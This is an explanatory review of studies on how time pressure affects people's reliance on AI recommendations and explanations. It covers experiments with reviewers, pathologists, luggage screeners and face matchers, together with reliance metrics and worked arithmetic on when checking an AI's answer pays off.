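# AI explanations when decisions must be made quickly

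## What an AI explanation is for and how reliance on AI is measured

An AI decision aid recommends an answer to a case, and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation. Many aids also show an explanation, which is material that supports the recommendation, such as highlighted words, a rule or a written reason. Designers add explanations to help people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Researchers have mostly tested this on participants who could take as long as they liked, but emergency room doctors and pilots often have to decide quickly.

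In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked paid online workers to decide whether hotel reviews of 45 to 120 words were written by real guests or made up. Workers saw a 30-second countdown for each review and earned a bonus of 50 US cents for a correct answer within that time. They first answered unaided. They then saw an AI recommendation, such as "deceptive", with a written reason, such as that the review praised the hotel too much and mentioned no drawback, and could keep or change their answer. People working alone get about 55 per cent of such reviews right, so they have good reason to want help. The classifier behind the recommendations was right on 86 per cent of its test reviews, but the researchers chose the reviews for the experiment so that it was wrong on half of them, and they did not tell the workers how accurate it was.

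### What the explanation has to do

An explanation should give the worker a reason to switch when the recommendation is right and the worker's first answer is wrong, and it should expose the mistake when the recommendation is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate effects. It illustrates the first with a child who has only ever seen big dogs and takes a very small one for a rat. If the AI recommends "dog" and the display marks the part of the picture that led to that answer, the child can learn something new and check that it makes sense. The second effect depends on the person noticing that the reason does not hold up. The paper does not predict whether explanations help or hurt when the recommendation is wrong, because people may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, which makes the wrong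 recommendation more convincing.

Both effects take time. The worker has to read the reason, go back to the review, find what the reason refers to and judge whether it supports the verdict. In the hotel case, the reason may be true and the verdict false, since real guests also write glowing reviews. Accepting the recommendation requires none of this work, and getting the impression that the AI is competent requires very little. A deadline could therefore plausibly remove the benefit of an explanation but leave its persuasive effect.

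Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person can learn to spot, from random errors, which have no such pattern. If all of an AI's errors are random, checking individual cases gains nothing, however much time is available, and the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI.

### Forms of explanation

The simplest form of explanation is highlighting. Schemmer et al. and Haduong and Smith both coloured words using LIME, a method that estimates how strongly each word contributed to a classifier's decision. People take in coloured words quickly but may not know how to use them. For example, Haduong and Smith's display linked "is", among other words, to genuine reviews, while their participants reported looking for typos, grammar and odd punctuation.

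An explanation can be a fact that the person can verify. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked participants to choose medicines for sick aliens, using a list of logical rules and a list of observed symptoms. In one puzzle, the AI recommendation is tranquilizers, and the explanation is that the alien has low blood pressure. Low blood pressure is not an observed symptom, but one rule derives it from brain fog, which is. A second rule derives tranquilizers from low blood pressure, migraine, thirst and bloating, all of which the alien has. Participants can therefore confirm with two look-ups that tranquilizers work. But vitamins also work, and participants must compare the rules to find out which medicine accounts for more symptoms. The researchers designed the puzzle this way so that participants could verify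 a second-best recommendation and wrongly stop there.

An explanation written by a language model reads like a colleague's reasoning, but its connection to the recommendation can be loose. Haduong and Smith gave ChatGPT a review and a label and asked it to explain the label, so it could have explained either label for the same review. Such an explanation may help a person think about the case, but it doesn't show how the classifier reached its verdict. The length of the text and the way it appears also matter. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) displayed the text word by word and started timing only when it was complete, so the response times exclude any reading participants did while the words were appearing.

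In human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines such as aircraft and control systems, transparency means how much an automated aid shows of its reasons and the outcomes it expects. This information is usually part of the working screen rather than a paragraph beside it. The closest example in the medical experiments is the interface in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), built for pathologists who estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. It displayed the AI's estimate, prototype examples meant to convey the model's reasoning, and the cells the model had detected. A pathologist can compare those detections with the tissue itself.

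### Forms of time pressure

In this literature, time pressure is a time limit that makes people decide faster than they otherwise would. Researchers impose it in several ways. Swaroop and colleagues showed participants a timer but did not enforce it. The timer started at 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange at 10 and red at zero, then counted into negative numbers while the participant kept working. Participants who had already given a first answer got 20 seconds, also unenforced, to reconsider it in light of the AI recommendation. A second timer showed the time left in the block. The comparison group had the same total time per block but saw no timers.

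Haduong and Smith's clock also ran into negative numbers, but workers who ran late lost the bonus. A stricter method is to take the case away or lock the screen. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, a 10-second countdown changed how the interface looked as it ran and limited what the pathologist could do once it expired. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) compared a 15-second limit (low pressure) with a 4-second limit (high pressure). Such a comparison has no group working without a time limit.

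Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had to look at a case before answering alone and how long they had to weigh the AI's suggestion afterwards. Shortening the first stage weakens people's initial answer, so they have less to judge the suggestion against. A short final stage doesn't affect the initial answer but leaves less time to read an explanation.

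*Offloading Score* (2026) tested a new measure of reliance on AI by giving programmers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with AI tools of their choice, with 20 people in each condition. The reasoning was that a valid measure should be higher for the people with less time. This assumes that time pressure increases reliance, but Rosbach and colleagues describe the earlier findings on this as mixed.

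These methods are not interchangeable, because a time limit does not always produce pressure. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a discussion of work by Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, who compared ways of calculating felt pressure from the time available and the time required. In a study of 197 people the best fit came from the shortfall as a share of the time required:

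pressure = (time required − time available) / time required

Suppose a worker needs 45 seconds to read a review and its explanation properly but has only 30. The shortfall is 15/45, or one third of the time needed. If the worker needs only 20 seconds, there is no shortfall. A longer explanation takes more time to read, so it can create pressure under a deadline that was comfortable without it. The formula doesn't account for all rushing, since workers in Haduong and Smith's timed condition averaged about 20 seconds and rushed although they had time to spare.

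Time pressure at work often comes from the number of cases waiting rather than from a countdown on each one, as Rosbach and colleagues point out for pathologists. Under a caseload, ten seconds saved on an easy case can be used on a hard one, which a fixed countdown per case doesn't allow. The alien study is closer to a caseload, since participants had to treat as many patients as they could within a block.

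### The measures

Researchers can record trust, which is an attitude, with a questionnaire. They measure reliance, which is behaviour, by comparing people's answers with the AI's recommendations. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people agree with, and underreliance is the share of its correct recommendations that they reject.

Researchers define overreliance differently. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out the possible combinations of first answer, AI advice and final answer under three schemes. In the traditional scheme, anyone who ends up agreeing with a wrong AI has overrelied. Schemmer and colleagues count only people who were right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 published papers and found that ten used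 the traditional scheme, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, and two used a third, named after the theory of technology dominance. This report uses the broader, traditional definition from here on, though its details vary between studies. Swaroop and colleagues, for example, also counted agreement with a second-best medicine as overreliance. Second-best medicines made up 20 per cent of their AI recommendations, and another 20 per cent were plainly wrong.

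Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures of the narrower idea. Both require the person to answer once before seeing the AI recommendation.

RAIR (relative AI reliance) = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

RSR (relative self-reliance) = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer / all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

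RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. An explanation should raise both. If RAIR rises while RSR falls, people are just following the AI more. The two are worth reporting separately because a combined score can improve when only one of them does. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants did not override wrong advice more often.

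For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice is the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. A pathologist who first estimates 20 per cent tumour cells, sees an AI recommendation of 40 and settles on 30 has a weight of advice of 10/20, or 0.5. A value of 0 means that the advice had no effect, and 1 means full adoption. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved on average about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice, although 50 per cent would be reasonable for well-meant and independent advice. The measure is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, and it falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it. Rosbach and colleagues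 therefore used a normalised version, which divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still remaining to the advice. This version always lies between 0 and 1, but it does not show whether the person moved towards the advice or away from it. If the pathologist had moved from 20 down to 10, the normalised figure would be 10/40, or 0.25, the same as for a move from 20 up to 25.

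Complementarity means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either is alone. This definition does not account for time. A team that only matches the AI's accuracy has not achieved complementarity, and it has also used a person's time.

### Twenty invented cases

Suppose two groups judge the same 20 cases, each with two possible answers. Working alone, a typical member of either group gets 14 right, and the AI gets 15 right. The groups differ only in how they respond to the AI's recommendations. Group A follows them readily, while group B mostly keeps its own answers.

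| First answer | AI recommendation | Cases | Right in the end, group A | Right in the end, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| wrong | right | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| right | wrong | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **15** | **15** |

Both groups finish with 15 right answers out of 20. The other measures separate them sharply.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
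|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 15/20 = 75% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Overreliance | 4/5 = 80% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Underreliance | 1/15 = 7% | 4/15 = 27% |
| RAIR | 4/5 = 80% | 1/5 = 20% |
| RSR | 1/4 = 25% | 4/4 = 100% |

Neither group achieves complementarity, because both get 75 per cent, the same as the AI alone. A person who switched as often as group A on the second row and kept their own answer as often as group B on the third would get 18 of 20 right, or 90 per cent. Explanations are supposed to bring this gain. Final accuracy alone would not show whether a group switched too rarely on the second row or too often on the third.

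The tie also depends on how accurate the AI is. If both groups keep the same habits, row by row, but the AI is right only half the time, group A drops to about 57 per cent and group B rises slightly to 77. If the AI is right nine times in ten, group A reaches 86 per cent and group B gets 74. Reliance that looks reckless in one experiment can be sensible in another, so a result on overreliance means little without the AI's accuracy. Haduong and Smith, like Schemmer and colleagues, used sets in which the AI was right half the time. Swaroop and colleagues set their AI's accuracy at 70 per cent, with half credit for a second-best medicine.

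### Agreement and cause

Group B's overreliance of 20 per cent comes entirely from the last row of the first table, the one case that its members got wrong before they saw anything from the AI. They would have "agreed" with the wrong AI at the same rate without ever seeing its recommendations. In group A, three of the four agreements are cases in which people gave up a right answer. If participants see the recommendation together with the case (AI-before), the researcher has only their final answers and cannot tell these two kinds of agreement apart. Researchers can use a separate group without AI to estimate how often people go wrong unaided on average, but not to identify which individual errors the AI caused. To identify those, they need each person to answer first and see the recommendation afterwards (AI-after). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) accordingly restricts its measures of appropriate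 reliance to the cases where the person and the AI at first disagreed.

The unaided answer can be collected well before the one given with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists judge the same images alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI. In 38 of 560 judgments, about 7 per cent, a correct unaided estimate became a wrong one that matched a wrong AI. Some of those estimates might have changed without the AI, because the same expert can read an image differently on another day. The 560 also include every case in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so the rate is bound to be far lower than one calculated, as RSR is, only on the cases where this error could happen.

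RAIR and RSR are calculated from few cases. Haduong and Smith's participants judged eight reviews in each pressure condition, and the AI was wrong on four of them. At 55 per cent accuracy, a participant would have been right at first on about two of those four, so a single changed answer could move that person's RSR by half the scale. A deadline also changes which cases count. If hurry makes first answers worse, RSR is based on the easier cases that people still got right, so it is not quite comparable with the RSR of an unhurried group.

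RAIR and RSR exclude cases where the person and the AI initially agree, so they also don't measure what happens when the AI confirms a person's mistake. This may make the person more confident and keep them from taking a second look. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), an earlier study from the same pathology group, calls this false confirmation.

Asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's recommendation may change the behaviour under study, because someone who has already committed to an answer may respond differently from someone who sees the case and the recommendation together. *Who Goes First?* (2022) therefore compared the two arrangements on chest X-rays. Of the 22 papers reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used the sequential arrangement and only four the simultaneous one, with some using both. Swaroop and colleagues describe the simultaneous arrangement as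 very common in practice, so the most detailed measurements come mostly from a way of working that many AI users never follow.

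## How deadlines change reliance on an AI recommendation

A deadline can change how people use a recommendation even when the screen shows nothing else. Most of the evidence comes from human-factors research on automated aids, many of them simulated, that give a verdict such as "target" or "no target". People using these aids get only the verdict, like someone who gets an AI recommendation without an explanation. In some experiments hurried people followed the aid more, and in others they did not. Rosbach and colleagues cite one of these experiments as evidence that people rely on aids less when time is critical.

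### Why a deadline might change reliance

The simplest explanation is effort. Checking a recommendation means doing at least part of the task oneself, while accepting it takes one keystroke, so people may stop working out the case and follow the aid as time runs short. In 2009, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested a similar idea by having participants plan simulated missile strikes. Participants matched missiles to missions, and the timing requirements changed towards the end. Under pressure, they used the automation significantly more often, but how they solved the problem did not change by a statistically significant amount, so people can evidently use a tool more without giving up their own method.

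Another account is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that people's later estimates move towards even an irrelevant number. If people start from the number and adjusting away from it takes effort, a deadline may make them stop sooner. The evidence that Rosbach and colleagues review is mixed. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people who predicted students' performance with an AI adjusted less when time was short, but Zong and Guo (2022) found no significant influence of time pressure on anchoring in consumers' price judgements. The expected effect on reliance also depends on which figure comes first. If the AI recommendation appears with the case, it is the anchor, and stopping early means more reliance. Stopping early would mean less reliance if people have just given their own estimate, because that is then the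 likelier anchor.

People in a hurry also skip information, and the effect on reliance depends on what they skip. If they inspect only part of an image, they have less evidence for questioning the AI's recommendation. The recommendation itself also takes time to notice and weigh, and people who ignore it rely on it less.

### When following more helps

A little arithmetic shows when extra following is useful. Take a task with two possible answers. Let *a* be the aid's accuracy, *p* the person's accuracy without it, and *f* the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the aid's answer. Assume that *f* is the same whether the aid is right or wrong. If both are right in a share *b* of the cases, then only the aid is right in *a* − *b* and only the person in *p* − *b*. The person keeps the shared right answers, gains a fraction *f* of those that only the aid had, and retains a fraction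 1 − *f* of those that only the person had:

accuracy together = b + f(a − b) + (1 − f)(p − b) = f × a + (1 − f) × p

The overlap *b* cancels out, so the joint accuracy of the person and the aid is an average of their separate accuracies, weighted by how often the person defers to the aid. Deferring more often therefore raises joint accuracy if the aid is more accurate than the person and lowers it if the aid is less accurate. Indiscriminate deference can never produce complementarity, because an average cannot exceed the larger of the two values.

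A deadline lowers *p*, the person's unaided accuracy, since hurried people make more mistakes, and it may raise *f*, the share of cases in which they follow the aid. Suppose that it cuts *p* from 80 to 70 per cent and doubles *f* from 0.3 to 0.6. With an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time, combined accuracy barely changes, from 84.5 to 85 per cent. With an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time, it falls from 74 to 64 per cent. If *f* had stayed at 0.3 under the deadline, combined accuracy would have been 77.5 per cent with the accurate aid and 67 per cent with the poor one. Following the aid more often therefore makes up for the accuracy lost to hurrying when the aid is accurate, and adds to the loss when it is poor.

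### Target detection

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was unreliable. The researchers saw time pressure as a possible way to reduce underreliance on good aids.

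In another paper by Rice and Keller from the same year, operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while operators under pressure tended to comply and matched or exceeded it. The formula gives accuracy equal to the aid's as *f* approaches 1. To exceed it, people must follow the aid more readily when it is right than when it is wrong. Reliability was very high in this line of work. The 2010 follow-up, *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, gave 72 students an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time.

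In 2013 *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* narrowed the claim, with results suggesting that hurrying people into following an aid helps only when the target is difficult to find. This makes sense if the benefit comes from the aid outperforming the person, since someone who finds an easy target unaided has little to gain from a good aid.

### Luggage and simulated medical images

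Later experiments did not reproduce the gain from time pressure. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), participants inspected X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, either alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before the inspection, and time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid. In the second, the aid gave its advice after the inspection, and time pressure harmed only the people who worked alone. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid by itself.

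Other researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from Rieger and Manzey's work. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on aids in time-critical situations. Salat, in the 2025 drone-operator study *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, states that time pressure may lead to overreliance and immediately cites their work as an example. Rieger and Manzey's main conclusions are about overall performance, which isn't enough to tell which reading is right. The joint accuracy of person and aid falls if people make more mistakes of their own but follow the aid as often as before, and also if they follow a poor aid more often.

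Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, studied how people search X-ray images of bags. They covered each image after a brief preview, and participants had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse. The 45 novices in the analysis had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time displayed its recommendation before the image appeared. In every 60 bags, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon.

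Accuracy was 90.4 per cent when participants had 10 seconds and 83.7 per cent when they had 5. It fell more for bags that contained a weapon, though this may be partly because the rules counted late answers as "no weapon". Participants also stopped searching harmless-looking bags earlier, both under time pressure and when they had an aid. But the two factors did not interact on any measure, so the experiment provided no evidence that hurried people relied more on the aid.

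Rieger and colleagues consider this sensible behaviour, because participants were more accurate alone (88.3 per cent) than with the aid (86.3 per cent). They also point out that the earlier target-detection studies used much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The first argument fits the 10-second group better than the 5-second group. Sensitivity measures how well answers separate dangerous bags from harmless ones, regardless of how readily a person says "weapon" in general. It was 2.81 for the 10-second group, 1.96 for the 5-second group and 2.59 for the aid alone. On this measure, the 5-second group would have done better to follow the aid more often.

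The accuracy scores could hardly have shown a change in how often participants followed the aid. The aid was 85 per cent accurate and unaided participants about 88 per cent, so even a jump from never following it to always following it would change joint accuracy by only about three points. Search time and the area uncovered are more informative here, and they showed no interaction either.

In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2024), participants searched a simulated medical image for target letters, alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure changed from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in the other. According to Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), time pressure reduced unaided performance, and the aid reduced this loss. Hurried participants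 with an aid also searched less of the image, which suggests that they relied on it more. The better aid is one plausible reason why this result differs from that of the luggage experiment with the 85 per cent aid.

### Following more often or being wrong more often

Hua and colleagues ran an experiment that can distinguish being more willing to follow an AI from having more occasions to follow it. They showed 129 online participants 78 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then answered without a time limit, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and answered again. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right in 92.3 per cent of trials.

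Participants changed their answer in 14.8 per cent of trials after a 10-second look and in 17.7 per cent after a 2-second look, a significant difference. The paper's title calls this increased reliance. But, as the researchers note, the shorter look also made participants' first answers worse, so they disagreed more often with a system that was mostly correct. The formula gives a rough estimate of *f*, the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the system's answer.

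| Viewing time | Right at first | Right after advice | Estimated share of disagreements in which people gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 0.49 |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 0.51 |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 0.50 |

The first-answer figures are estimates calculated from the published averages. By these estimates, people switched to the aid's answer in about half of the disagreements, regardless of viewing time. Time pressure led to more switches because it led to more wrong first answers. People should have switched far more often, because the aid's accuracy was known and much higher than their own. Their final accuracy was well below 92.3 per cent at every viewing time.

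The experiment is less informative about overreliance because the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time. On those trials, accuracy fell after the advice by 31 per cent of its initial value in the 10-second condition and by about 45 per cent in the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment with an easier face test showed the same general pattern but no significant effects, which the researchers attributed to participants already being very accurate without help.

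### Pathologists with ten seconds

Of the 28 participants in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 25 were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. They judged 20 tissue images alone and then 20 with the AI, and half of the images in each round had the 10-second countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* reports that the researchers first calculated that entering an estimate would take at least about seven seconds. Pilot testers found that too short, so the researchers set the limit at the average time of the fastest pilot tester. The image blurred after three quarters of the countdown, but participants could still submit a late answer.

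The AI was a working cell detector that was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype examples shown beside its estimate may have increased reliance on it.

The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that proportion of tumour cells. They also measured each estimate's distance from the true value in percentage points.

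| Measure | No time limit | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Right estimates overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight on the expert's earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

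The AI reduced the average error. The countdown also reduced the experts' accuracy less when they had the AI than when they didn't, although this interaction was not statistically significant. The AI did less well on the 25 per cent criterion. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold, and in 38 of those 67, the expert's earlier estimate had been right and the AI was wrong.

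These 38 cases are the 7 per cent mentioned earlier, which is a share of all assisted estimates, not just those with wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues compare this rate with rates of 6 to 11 per cent from a review of other medical fields. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, but they warn that 38 cases may be too few to detect an effect of time pressure.

The overturned estimates were, on average, about 8 points further from the truth under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the experts gave the AI more weight when hurried and so adopted more of its error. But chance could have produced the difference, since there were only 19 estimates in each condition and their spread implies a standard error of about 6 points for the difference. Rosbach and colleagues report it only as a descriptive result.

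The explanation also makes it hard to account for the size of the effect. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the experiment, gives the weight of advice in the overturned cases as 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. On a scale from 0 to 100, an extra weight of 0.07 can add at most 7 points of error, and only if the expert and the AI were at opposite ends of the scale. Most of the 8-point difference must come from something else, such as which images and experts happened to be among the 19 cases.

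The evidence that experts gave the AI more weight across all the estimates is stronger. The normalised weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant difference. For an expert who starts 20 points from the AI's estimate and moves towards it, this means moving 10.8 points instead of 9.6. The weights in the table come from a regression that predicts the assisted estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's, and they changed in the same direction.

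Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring on the AI, but part of it may come from the two-week gap. An expert who sees an image again will give a somewhat different estimate even without an AI. Because the AI's estimate carries information about the true value, the expert's new estimate will tend to move toward the AI's, even if the expert ignored it. This tendency is stronger when the first estimates are less accurate, as they were under time pressure. A deadline can therefore raise measured reliance just by making first answers worse, as in the face experiment. A second round without the AI would have shown how much the estimates would have moved anyway.

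The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own earlier estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They also relied on the AI less when they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates. These analyses combine timed and untimed cases, so they do not show whether experience protects people under a deadline.

### Agreement under a deadline

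*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) examines whether pathologists accept wrong advice more readily if it resembles their own wrong estimate. It matches the 2026 paper in the number of experts, their ages and experience, the images and the countdown, so the two papers almost certainly analyze the same data and do not independently confirm each other.

The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, the preference for evidence that supports what one already thinks, but concluded that time pressure appeared to weaken it. They selected cases in which the expert's final, AI-assisted estimate was more than 5 points off and erred in the same direction as both the expert's first estimate and the AI's. They then compared how far the first and final estimates were from the AI's. The slope linking the two distances was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it.

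A person who always moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the AI leaves 1 − *w* of the original distance, however large it was. Slopes of 0.65 and 0.56 then correspond to weights of 0.35 and 0.44, so the flatter slope under pressure could simply reflect the increase in reliance already described.

The researchers recognised that a constant weight could produce such a slope, so they ran a second test. Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 when it was within 15 points of their own wrong estimate, and 0.43 when it was further away. This is better evidence of confirmation bias, but the researchers did not repeat the test separately for timed and untimed cases, so it remains unknown whether a deadline weakens the bias itself.

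### Accuracy, the length of the limit and the cost of checking

Differences in the quality of the aid explain some of the conflict between the experiments. Rice's participants gained from following an aid far better than they were at speed, while the luggage screeners had an aid no better than they were unaided. People also need to know whether the aid is better than they are. Hua and colleagues told participants the system's accuracy. Rieger and colleagues said only that the aid could miss a threat or raise a false alarm, so participants had to infer its quality from experience, with little time to do so at 5 seconds per bag.

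How much pressure a time limit creates depends on how long the task takes. People who compare faces without a limit take about 5 to 6 seconds on average, according to Hua and colleagues. By the measure of felt pressure described earlier, a 2-second view is roughly 60 to 67 per cent shorter than the time they would use, while a 10-second view gives them enough time. In the luggage experiment, participants with 10 seconds spent about 3 seconds on bags with a weapon and 6.5 on bags without one. A 5-second limit was therefore long enough for bags with a weapon but nearly a quarter shorter than the time they usually spent on bags without one. A tighter limit might have produced the greater dependence that Rice and colleagues reported.

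The programmers in *Offloading Score* had either one hour or four to build a whole application, and could choose which pieces of AI output to check. The study assumes that a shorter limit increases reliance, but the experiments on single decisions support this only under some conditions. A measure of reliance that did not rise under the one-hour limit would therefore not necessarily be a bad one.

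A recommendation can also be easy or hard to check. If a luggage-screening aid reports a weapon without marking its location, the screener can stop searching once they find it. If the aid reports no weapon, only a complete search can confirm this, and participants with an aid cut that search short. Hua and colleagues removed the photographs before the advice appeared, so participants could compare it only with what they remembered. Pathologists could have checked the aid's percentage properly only by counting cells, which takes too long even in routine work. In each task, the deadline took away time people needed to find the aid's mistake, whatever their general attitude to the aid.

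Making an AI's recommendations easier to check does not by itself stop deadlines from increasing overreliance. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, participants could confirm with a few look-ups that a medicine would work for an alien, but their overreliance still rose under time pressure.

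## The time it takes to read an explanation, and whether people read it

Participants in the alien experiment could check a recommendation with a few look-ups, but they still overrelied more when time was short. This may have been a mistake or a sensible use of limited time, depending on how much a check improved accuracy and what they could have done instead.

### When checking pays

Take a task with two possible answers and an AI that is right in a share *a* of cases. Someone who accepts every recommendation is right equally often. Now suppose that the person checks each recommendation by reading the explanation and comparing it with the case. The check catches a share *c* of the wrong recommendations, and since there are only two answers, rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one. But the check also leads the person to reject a share *r* of the right recommendations. Compared with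 accepting everything, accuracy changes by

gain from checking = (1 − a) × c − a × r

Suppose checking takes *t* seconds, and each second spent elsewhere would produce *v* right answers. Checking is worthwhile if it adds more than *t* × *v* right answers.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and reading its explanation lets a person catch half of its mistakes but also leads them to wrongly reject 5 per cent of its right recommendations. Reading then adds an average of 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.115 right answers per case. If it takes 15 seconds, and each second spent on other work would produce 0.005 right answers, the person gives up 0.075 right answers and reading is worthwhile. If each second would produce 0.01, the person gives up 0.15 and should accept the recommendation without reading the explanation.

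The same check becomes less useful as the AI gets better.

| AI accuracy | Gain from checking | Longest check that pays if v = 0.005 | Longest check that pays if v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.115 | 23 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| 80% | 0.060 | 12 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 90% | 0.005 | 1 second | 0.5 seconds |
| 95% | −0.0225 | none | none |

When the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, checking its answers lowers accuracy even if the time spent doesn't matter. In 100 cases, checking corrects 2.5 of the AI's 5 mistakes but changes 4.75 of its 95 right answers to wrong ones. Checking of this quality improves accuracy only if the AI's own accuracy is below c / (c + r), or about 91 per cent, where c is the share of mistakes corrected and r is the share of right answers made wrong.

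This assumes that all errors are equally bad. If an AI recommends "no tumour", wrongly accepting the recommendation leads to a missed tumour, and wrongly rejecting it leads to a false alarm. If a missed tumour counts three times as much as a false alarm, the gain from a quick check of the 95 per cent accurate AI becomes 3 × 0.025 − 0.0475 = 0.0275, so the check is worthwhile again.

How much a second matters depends on the kind of time limit, and it can matter a great deal when there is a long queue of cases. Suppose that accepting a recommendation from the 70 per cent AI takes 10 seconds, and that cases at the end of the queue get no answer. Each second spent accepting recommendations then yields 0.07 right answers, so a 15-second check gains 0.115 right answers but takes time that would have produced about one. When each case has its own countdown, saving a second gains almost nothing if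 the person answers in time, but the deadline makes the check worse. If hurry cuts *c* from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises *r* from 0.05 to 0.1, the gain with the 70 per cent AI falls from 0.115 to −0.01, and the person would do slightly better by accepting everything.

### What makes a check cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) explains overreliance in similar terms. It argues that people choose, perhaps without being aware of it, between doing the task themselves, checking the AI and simply accepting its answer. They weigh what each option requires, such as effort and time, against its benefits, such as accuracy or a reward. Other researchers had blamed overreliance on cognitive biases or misplaced trust. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the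 trouble.

Many of the disappointing results with explanations could be due to people often not bothering to check the AI when that means doing the whole task again. In one experiment, people answered reading comprehension questions with the help of the AI's written reasoning, which took about as much effort to read as the passage itself. In another, they estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation was a breakdown by ingredient, which was about as hard to check as it was to judge the meal directly.

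The researchers tested the account in five experiments with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. With easy mazes, people overrelied on the AI as much with explanations as without them. With harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, because following the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

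The account predicts more overreliance under a deadline unless the explanation makes the AI's answer very quick to check. The maze experiments did not test this, because they varied effort and pay but not time. Vasconcelos and colleagues also focus on overreliance, which corresponds to *c* in the formula. An explanation that helps people catch more of the AI's mistakes can still lower accuracy if it also leads them to reject more of its right answers.

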